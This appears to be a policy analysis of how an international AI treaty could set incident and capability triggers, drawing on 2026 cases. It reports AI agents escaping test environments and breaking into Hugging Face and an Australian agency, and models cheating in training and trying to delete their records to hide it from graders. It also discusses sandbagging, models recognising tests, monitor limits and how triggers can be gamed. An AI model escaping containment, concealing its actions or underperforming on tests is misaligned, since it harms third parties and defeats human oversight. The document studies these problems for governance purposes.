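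The main duty to report incidents has to fall on the developer, because victims can't be relied on to detect an attack or trace its source. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did but could not say where it came from, and Services Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI told it. OpenAI was the only party that could have explained both events.

### Warnings, or matters for one company?

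OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world, evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, took it as a reason to stop making models smarter, which he thought would probably require global collaboration. The Australian review took a similar but milder view, that the Medicare incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

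Others saw a security failure at one company. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have dealt with cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the same abilities also help defenders. He added that a frightening story suits a company that needs to raise money, because investors take danger as a sign of power. Nishan Mills of La Trobe University, quoted by Scimex (2026), objected to the phrase "rogue AI" because, in his view, the system had no malicious intentions and was pursuing the very narrow goal it had been given. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, said that an environment with any link to the outside was never sealed.

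The incident matters beyond OpenAI, even though the sceptics appear to be right about its cause. People at the company chose to reduce the safeguards, and better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in. Chernobyl also had causes inside one plant, and neighbouring countries still wanted to be told. The harm from the break-in was limited in large part because the models were looking for test answers, which they were likely to find on a platform for AI research. If the search had led them to a hospital's network, the same failure of containment could have hurt people.

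The commercial motive is a stronger reason to distrust OpenAI's description than to oppose reporting rules. If companies gain from dramatic disclosures and lose from embarrassing ones, voluntary reporting will give governments a distorted selection of incidents. OpenAI published the Hugging Face case, which the victim had already made public, within a day of making the connection. It took 29 days to send an email about the Australian case, which nobody else knew about. These are only two cases, and the second came out of a huge retrospective search, so the delay may have been innocent.

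According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its own model had compromised three organisations from a partner's test environment. Two competing developers had thus disclosed break-ins at four organisations within ten days. One break-in can be a company's mistake, but several involving different developers suggest a problem with the technology or with how the whole industry tests it, which a regulator in one country can't fix alone.

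### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports four requests that bear on triggers:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.
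- Altman called for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify incidents, with secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed notification of incidents "significant to global security".
- Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full record of what an agent did.

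The three proposals agree on reporting but would cover different things. Amodei's wording might exclude both of the summer's break-ins, since neither threatened global security by itself. What Bengio's would cover depends entirely on the definition governments choose. Delangue's would give other countries the most evidence, but would also provide a working guide to the attack unless someone first removed the dangerous parts. Nobody is reported to have proposed that an incident should trigger a meeting.

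A treaty could reconcile these by attaching different consequences to different events. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A model leaves its test environment or enters someone else's system without permission | The developer reports to its government within five days of the first record, and the government informs the other parties |
| The affected system is in another country, or two or more developers report such events within 90 days | Technical officials from the parties meet within a week |
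| An AI system causes deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure across a border, or is still active and nobody can stop it | Any party can call a session of all the parties |

Under these rules, officials would have met in early August over the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and again in late August over the Australian intrusion, when OpenAI's record of it was still fresh. Neither case would have justified a full session. That is probably the right result, because states had no accusation to judge and no continuing danger to stop. The main thing they lacked was a shared account of how the models got out.

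The rule about a system that nobody can stop applies whether or not the system has caused damage. For about a week in July, OpenAI's models were moving through computer systems at two companies before OpenAI understood what was happening. A developer that discovers a similar incident in progress can't yet know how much harm it will do, and other governments may need to protect their networks within hours. Those governments would need a warning first and could meet afterwards. The channel that the United States and China are setting up could carry such a warning, once both governments have agreed to use it for this kind of event.

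## Could a jump in AI capability serve as a trigger?

An incident trigger works only after an AI system has done something it should not have. A capability trigger would bring governments together earlier, when a system becomes able to do something dangerous but before anyone has used it that way. It would mainly serve to catch a capability jump, an advance that is larger or earlier than the parties had planned for. Governments could look for a jump using four measures: the computing power used in training, test scores, the danger thresholds in developers' own safety policies, and the judgement of an expert panel. The events of 2026 suggest that a trigger based on numbers alone would often have brought governments together with nothing to decide. Expert judgement did better but came months late.

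### Why act before any harm

Some decisions are useful only if they are made early. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its files, although a developer can switch off one that runs on its own servers. Defences also take time to build, particularly if they involve replacing software in banks, hospitals and power stations.

Nuclear inspectors already monitor capability. They track how far a country has enriched its uranium because material close to weapons grade is dangerous before anyone builds a bomb. But physicists know exactly how enrichment relates to a bomb, and nobody knows as well how an AI capability relates to harm. The skill of finding flaws in a bank's software, for example, can help an attacker exploit them or help the bank repair them. A capability trigger will therefore produce more false alarms than an incident trigger, which is a reason for it to lead only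 to a meeting or a request for information.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while creating a model. It gives earlier warning than the other three measures because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. A treaty could require notice of large training runs, and inspectors could compare the notice with a data centre's chips and electricity use. Without inspections, outsiders have to guess the amount of compute from a company's total supply of chips.

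A compute trigger misses every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power. Suppose a treaty sets its trigger at 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could stay just below the trigger and still build a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the trigger was set.

Anthropic may already be speeding up its AI development in a way that a compute trigger would miss. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. A compute trigger would still give governments advance notice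 of a large model, but not of what the model will be able to do.

### Test scores and task length

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Anyone with access to a model can repeat such tests, so governments don't have to take the developer's word for the result. But testers need a finished model, and outsiders usually have to wait for its release.

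Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR (2026) reports that most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less. Once models can complete nearly all of them, the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they grow.

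A high score can overstate what a model can do at work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs, and that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

A low score can also mislead, even if nobody has deliberately distorted the test. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking the model Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. The model first replied that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher pushed it to keep trying, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who had accepted the first answer would have recorded that the model lacked this ability.

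A treaty could instead set its trigger on the speed of progress, since a jump is a break from the expected path. But the measured speed depends heavily on the method used. The *Overview* of an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, gives an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on when the faster period is taken to begin. METR's later estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If the treaty required a meeting whenever progress doubled in speed, one reasonable method would trigger it and another would not. The parties could fix the method in a technical annex to make the results consistent, but this would not ensure that they were correct.

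### What high scores meant in a laboratory

By mid-2025 the best models outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, and governments worried that the models could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without help from other people, on tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus.

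Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues think beginners may know too little to notice such mistakes, though the trial did not test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

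This doesn't prove the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A trigger based on biology benchmarks could have fired in 2025 over a danger that turned out to be modest at most. A trigger based on laboratory trials would be more realistic but slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after their trial's last session, and by then developers had released better models. Governments could use benchmarks to decide which models to test in laboratory trials, so long as they don't treat a high score as proof of danger.

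### Developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy lists dangerous abilities that would require stronger precautions. The CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. MCNAIR, which externally reviewed one of Anthropic's decisions, describes the CB-2 question as whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Another threshold covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research.

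These thresholds are closer than compute or general test scores to what a treaty's parties would care about. But the developer defines each threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed it. MCNAIR points out that the CB-2 decision depends mostly on exercises with human participants, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic reworded several in August 2026, and the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify any threshold that a model crosses without apparent harm. That may be sensible for a company that set a threshold too low, but if a treaty's trigger depended on that threshold, the company could change the trigger too. The treaty would need its own definition, the same for every developer.

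No list of thresholds covers every danger. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. According to *Section 1* of the online summary, the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. If a treaty had relied on that policy to decide when to convene, the model would not have triggered a meeting.

### An expert panel

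A panel can weigh evidence that nobody thought to put in a formula. The nearest example is METR's work at Anthropic, although METR is a private group, not an international body. METR studied staffing records, staff surveys and internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Other experts can't properly check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is fair, because details of how a company improves its models could spread the abilities that governments fear. A treaty could let a small panel see all the evidence and publish only its conclusions. The panel would also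 need a right of access, since a company under suspicion has little reason to grant access voluntarily.

Experts can be wrong in both directions. They expected too much of the beginners in the laboratory and too little of AI in 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a METR researcher, reported that forecasts made on 14 January already looked much too cautious a few weeks later. A panel would mostly judge existing models, which is easier than forecasting. But to call something a jump, the panel must also know what governments had reasonably expected.

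### HAWK: a discovery that needed no session

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

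| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff can use an early version of the model |
| 7 April | Anthropic tells the public about the model |
| June | Anthropic tells HAWK's designers about the attack |
| 20 July | Researchers release a benchmark for attacks on ciphers |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes the attack |

A compute trigger might have fired when Anthropic trained the model, but it would not have pointed to cryptography. General test scores would have given a warning in April, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. A trigger based on code-breaking tests would have been late, because the benchmark described by The Hacker News (2026) did not exist until July, when HAWK's designers had already known of the attack for weeks. An expert panel could have acted in June if Anthropic had told it about the attack.

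States would have had very little to decide. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems, and the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Its designers withdrew it, which Wetmore takes as a sign that the review process worked (*Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026). The OECD nevertheless lists the discovery in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (*Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, 2026), so a treaty that used that list to define its triggers would have included the discovery.

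The case would have been very different if the model had broken a cipher that banks and governments rely on, but an announced session would still have been a poor first step, because it would have alerted attackers before anyone had installed a replacement. Governments would first have needed a confidential warning. Anthropic gave the American government and industry partners advance copies of its results, but it does not mention giving them to other governments. An agreement could require that such a warning reach all the parties.

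### Riemann: an alarm named in advance

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

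Few events fit the idea of a capability jump better. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared it to a company announcing a huge stock of enriched uranium. If a treaty had named the hypothesis as a milestone, its trigger would have been met within a day, and no one could have disputed that the event had happened.

But ministers would have had little to discuss, because the proof itself threatened nobody. The worry is that the same ability will speed up AI research or carry over to dangerous work, though Williams notes that it might extend little beyond mathematics and coding. The uranium comparison holds only if the ability does extend further. A milestone like this is a poor reason to summon every government, though it does justify asking experts what else the model can do.

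### Mythos 5.2: a threshold that stayed silent

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that judgment but complains that the company never explained what result would have changed it.

In one published exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. That result would have triggered an emergency session under a treaty with a limit of ten days, but not under one with a limit of 20. Yet no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model was still poor at judging which ideas were really new. An emergency session was therefore probably unwarranted, though states might still have wanted to see the evidence for themselves.

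### The stronger case for a meeting

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) made a less famous finding that gave governments more to decide. It concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though Anthropic had judged that they had not. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it published its view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

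In July, states could usefully have asked whether other developers were seeing the same acceleration, who should check, and what precautions should follow if it continued. A meeting of technical officials would have been enough for that.

| Event | Training compute | Test scores | Developer's threshold | Expert panel | Did states have anything to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Perhaps, months before | General scores in April, specific ones too late | No | From June, if told | Only who should be warned |
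| Riemann proof | Perhaps, without pointing to mathematics | Yes, if the treaty named the problem | No | Probably, to ask what else the model could do | No |
| Mythos 5.2 and biology | Perhaps, without pointing to biology | Depends on the limit | No | Probably not | Very little |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | No, compute does not explain it | Depends on the method | No, though METR disagreed in part | Yes, but in November | Yes |

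The "perhaps" entries depend on where a treaty set its compute limit. That is part of the problem, because these models would have exceeded a low limit, but so would many others that gave no cause for concern.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company described it publicly. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) still called the model unreleased a day after the HAWK announcement. Selected partners had access by then, but most researchers and foreign governments could not test it themselves. A company might also keep its best model for its own research and never release it.

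Releasing a model to the public solves only part of the problem. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Only authorised organisations can use the version without these safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Testing the public version for dangerous abilities therefore mostly measures the safeguards, which a thief or a determined attacker might get around.

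A capability trigger would have to apply when a developer first uses a model internally. The developer could notify its government at that point and give authorised testers the version without safeguards. Governments will worry that foreign testers could steal the model or learn how it works. To protect the model better, testers could work under supervision on the developer's own computers and leave with only the scores, though this would still reveal how far ahead the developer was.

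### When progress never pauses

A fixed threshold works badly as a trigger when the measured quantity keeps rising. AI settled a fairly well-known problem in geometry in May 2026 and a Millennium Problem in September. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. A trigger set to fire only at the first important AI proof would have fired in May and never again, while one set to fire at every important proof would have fired hundreds of times in a single day in October.

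A trigger based on growth instead of fixed capability levels would still be difficult to set. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, as forecast. A rule that calls a meeting at every doubling would produce three a year, even if governments were coping well. A rule that calls one only when progress beats the forecast would produce none. Yet after a year models could handle tasks eight times as long, which could be dangerous even without a sudden jump.

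Developers' thresholds can fail in the same gradual way. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, although Anthropic (2026) called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and Anthropic later repeated it for Mythos 5.2. Each model was only a little better than the last, so no single release looked like the moment to act. Mowshowitz doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden change in advance.

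Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on assessing the overall risk, as *Section 2* of the online summary explains. A treaty could use both. A developer whose model crossed a numerical threshold would have to give its evidence to an expert panel, which could then call a meeting of officials or, in a serious case, of all the parties. The threshold would ensure that someone examined the model, since the panel can't review a model nobody has told it about. The panel would add judgement, which the World Bank's pandemic bonds lacked when their fixed conditions missed a major Ebola epidemic.

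The parties would also have to decide how to set a new threshold after one is crossed. They could require the panel to propose the next one before it finishes its review. If governments then failed to agree, a default in the treaty could apply, such as a threshold ten times higher than the last. Without a default, one state could block a new trigger by refusing to negotiate.

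## How could an AI trigger be gamed, and how could a treaty guard against it?

Thresholds and expert panels depend on information that several actors would have reasons to distort. A government might call a meeting to slow down a rival, or block a meeting about itself. A developer might choose tests that keep a model under a threshold. An AI system might also behave differently during a test, which would mislead everyone, including its developer.

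### Governments

Suppose one country's AI companies are 12 weeks ahead of another's. If each complaint leads to a four-week pause while governments investigate, three complaints wipe out the lead, even if all of them are false. An investigation could also reveal how the rival's best model works. If an emergency meeting fails, the government that called it can use the failure as grounds for leaving the treaty, as Russia cited the failed 2007 conference when it suspended the CFE Treaty.

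A government under suspicion benefits from delaying a meeting. It can ask its allies not to support the request for one, try to get the item removed from the agenda, or move to adjourn, as opponents of the shipping framework did in 2025. It can also ignore the call to meet.

Starting with confidential talks between officials makes a false complaint less rewarding, because the accuser gets no publicity. But secrecy can help governments hide a real incident, and a few days' warning is enough time to delete records. A treaty can reduce both risks by including every party in the talks and requiring the developer to preserve its records from the start.

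A panel of experts could then screen the evidence before anyone calls a full session. This takes time, and governments may fill the panel with loyal appointees. A second screen also misses some real emergencies, so the parties need a way to overrule the panel.

A limited agenda keeps a meeting about one incident from turning into a general attack on a country's AI policy, though discussing related developments then requires a separate request. Automatic closure prevents a session from staying open for decades, as the UN General Assembly emergency session that began in 1997 has. But the accused state can stall until the session closes, so days on which it withholds evidence shouldn't count towards the time limit.

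### Developers

A trigger can take up a developer's staff time, bring bad publicity and perhaps force a pause while its competitors carry on. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. The same pressure would apply to reporting. A company could run the tests on which its model looks least dangerous, delay the others, or keep the model internal if the rules apply only on release. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally.

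Companies can also benefit from narrow definitions. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July. The bill would require developers to report a loss of control, but only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so the bill might well exempt the incident its sponsors cited.

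The wording of a result can matter as much as the test. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low, so the omission isn't proof of bad faith. But if a treaty had set its trigger at 2, the choice between two defensible sentences would have decided whether governments heard about the speed-up.

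Triggers can also fail when nobody is cheating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous content. A treaty that treated every late report as fraud would punish companies for looking back through their records.

A promise not to penalise prompt notification makes it less risky for companies to be honest. But a careless company could report quickly and then claim immunity, so the promise should cover only the act of reporting and leave the company liable for what it did.

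Employees could report what their managers leave out. Benton published his warning after leaving Anthropic, and a protected channel would let people raise concerns without resigning. The channel would also attract exaggerated complaints and give foreign intelligence services a pretext for contacting staff. Governments would have to exempt these reports from their own secrecy laws, which they would probably find harder than promising not to punish a company.

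### AI systems

A model's test results can mislead even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Developers train a model by rewarding results that satisfy a grader. If cheating earns the reward, training reinforces cheating, and if hidden cheating earns it more often, training reinforces the hiding too. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might then behave well only in the test. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Either way, a trigger based on test results would not go off.

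OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to it. The models sometimes tried to delete or change their own records to hide the cheating from the grader, but their written reasoning revealed these attempts. Monitoring that reasoning is therefore a useful check, as long as the reasoning continues to reflect what a model is doing.

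The British government's AI Security Institute found a different problem when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognised the test. Improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models recognised the test, the result is very weak evidence of how they would behave outside it.

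Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company may underestimate how often models are aware of being tested. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

The best protection is to have several triggers that don't all rely on how a model behaves in tests. Three independent sources raised alarms in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days before OpenAI's own alert, and the British institute published its findings on Mythos 5 on 4 August. Later that month, while assembling transcripts (records of what its models had done) to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that those transcripts led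 the company to a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

Every extra trigger brings more false alarms, however, and triggers that all draw on one company's records add little protection.

### How far METR could check Anthropic

A screening panel would have to judge developers' claims about their own models, as METR has done with Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

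Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

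The review shows that outsiders can publicly disagree with a developer while accepting its main conclusion. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent but not check the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the review, though it did neither.

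METR has since had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". METR's study of faster AI research, published in November, drew on this kind of access. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed much of its evidence before publication. A treaty should include the same right, so that readers at least know when important evidence is missing.

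That study also shows how slow thorough screening can be. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Seven experts would need four weeks to do the same work, even if they could divide it perfectly. In an emergency, a panel could answer only a much narrower question.

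Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

METR's published criticisms suggest that Anthropic does not control METR's conclusions, and METR took no payment for the November study apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Gyges is right that a check the company can cancel is weak. A treaty could make access a legal right and have governments fund the panel. Social ties are harder to avoid because so few people can do this work. Benton, for example, is moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR. A rule against such moves would make the panel more independent but less expert.

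A shared panel would also have to cover competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four are American and joined voluntarily, so the pilot is weak evidence of whether China would open its developers to foreign experts.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration, with invented numbers, for an agreement between five states.

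1. A developer must report to its government within five days of its own first record that a model has left its test environment or entered someone else's system without permission, including during a test. The government must notify the other parties within 24 hours of receiving the report.
2. Any party may notify an event that it suspects, with its evidence, even if it cannot name the developer. A developer's employees may report to the panel in confidence, and the panel may issue a notice without naming them. The parties must protect employees who report honestly from retaliation.
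3. After a notice, every party asks its developers whether their models were involved, and those developers must preserve their records. Officials from all five parties consult in private within three days.
4. A panel of seven independent experts examines the records on the developer's premises. Within seven days of the notice, it decides by at least four votes whether there is credible evidence of a grave event. That means deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure across a border, or a system that is still active and that nobody can stop. If a party or developer withholds records, the panel may assume that the answer is yes.
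5. If the panel says yes, any party may call a session. If it says no, three parties may. The session opens within ten days of the request and may discuss only the event in the notice.
6. Two parties that believe a system is still out of control may skip the panel, and the session then opens by video within 48 hours. They lose this right for a year if the panel later finds no credible evidence.
7. By four votes, the session may order further inspection or a pause of up to 14 days in the use of the model. Adjourning the session also takes four votes.
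8. The session and its measures end after 30 days unless four parties renew them. Days on which anyone withholds records do not count. No party may notify the same facts again within a year without new evidence.
9. A notice given on time is not an admission of fault, and no party may penalise a state or developer merely for giving it.

Under the four-vote rule, no state can block a pause alone, but any two can. The United States and China might both refuse to join on those terms. If so, the parties could give them a veto over the pause while still letting other parties call the session.

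### July 2026 under the clause

Suppose the clause had been in force in 2026 and the United States had been a party. Most of the dates of the events come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent on the internet without permission | A report by about 31 May and notice to the other parties a day later |
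| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unusual activity by agents in a test, which they allow to continue | Probably another report, by 2 July |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down | A report by 10 July, once they link this to the agents |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route, a day after testing resumes | Nothing yet, because nobody has noticed |
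| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing yet from OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The United States may notify a suspected event |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at OpenAI | A report by 24 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two and tells Hugging Face | The same report, now with a likely victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | If it also reports to Washington, notice to the other parties by 22 July |
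| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the main model | Private consultation by this date |
| 29 July | OpenAI announces that outside assessors are at work | The panel's decision by this date |

If OpenAI had reported the first event on time, the panel would have decided by about 8 June, roughly a month before the break-in. It would probably have said no, since the agent had done little harm. But its experts would have seen the records and could have asked whether the agents still had a way out. Closing the first route would not have been enough, because the agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw. Halting training earlier might have helped more, since the models behind the July activity had trained while agents could share what they had learned on an improvised message board.

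OpenAI might easily have missed those early deadlines unintentionally, because the managers in charge did not understand the signs. The notice from Hugging Face's government would then have mattered more. Hugging Face did not yet know which language model had attacked it, as Simon Willison notes on his weblog, but the clause allows for that. If the United States had notified the other parties on 17 July, every developer would have had to check its own records, and OpenAI might have found the connection a day or two sooner.

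If the United States had waited until 22 July, the panel would have decided after OpenAI stopped the main model. It would probably have found no grave event, so no single party could have called a session. Governments would still have had an independent account of the evidence about four weeks before OpenAI's full report of 26 August. That account would have been preliminary. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, were still working on their outside assessment of the models' behaviour, according to OpenAI.

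### A false accusation under the clause

Suppose a faulty transformer causes a blackout in one of the five states, and this state's AI companies are well behind a rival state's. Its government blames an AI agent from the rival's leading company and gives notice, which requires the company to preserve its records at once. By day three, officials have met in private, and the accusing government has shown them data from its power stations that do not point to any AI system.

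The panel visits the company, finds no sign that its agents reached the power network and rejects the claim by day seven. The accuser now needs the support of two other parties to call a session. If it has only one ally, the case ends, and it cannot raise the same facts again for a year. If the accuser made an honest mistake, it can drop the charge without public embarrassment.

With two allies, the accuser could get a session by day 17 if they asked on day seven. But it would need a fourth vote for a pause, so the accused state and the remaining party could together block one. Without renewal, the session would end by day 47. The accuser and one ally could also claim that the agent was still active and get a meeting within 48 hours, but they would use up that shortcut for a year and still could not order a pause alone.

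Even if the company won, its staff would have spent a week helping the panel, and seven outsiders would have seen sensitive records. The panel could limit the damage by examining only the relevant days and giving governments a finding without the technical details.

### What the clause could not prevent

The clause could not stop the accuser from repeating its story on television on the first day. It also could not force a government to obey a pause or stay in the agreement. Two parties that agreed to protect each other's companies could block every pause, although the others could still meet and publish what they knew.

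A government and a developer could also hide an incident together. The other parties would then depend on an employee willing to take a serious risk, or on a victim able to trace the attack. If the panel's members owed their careers to governments or AI companies, they could use the safeguards against false complaints to dismiss valid ones.

Some incidents would still go unreported because developers honestly failed to notice them. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January and came to light in August. A five-day deadline cannot start until the records contain something that a person or a monitoring system can recognise. An AI system that concealed its actions well enough might leave nothing for the developer to report or the panel to examine.
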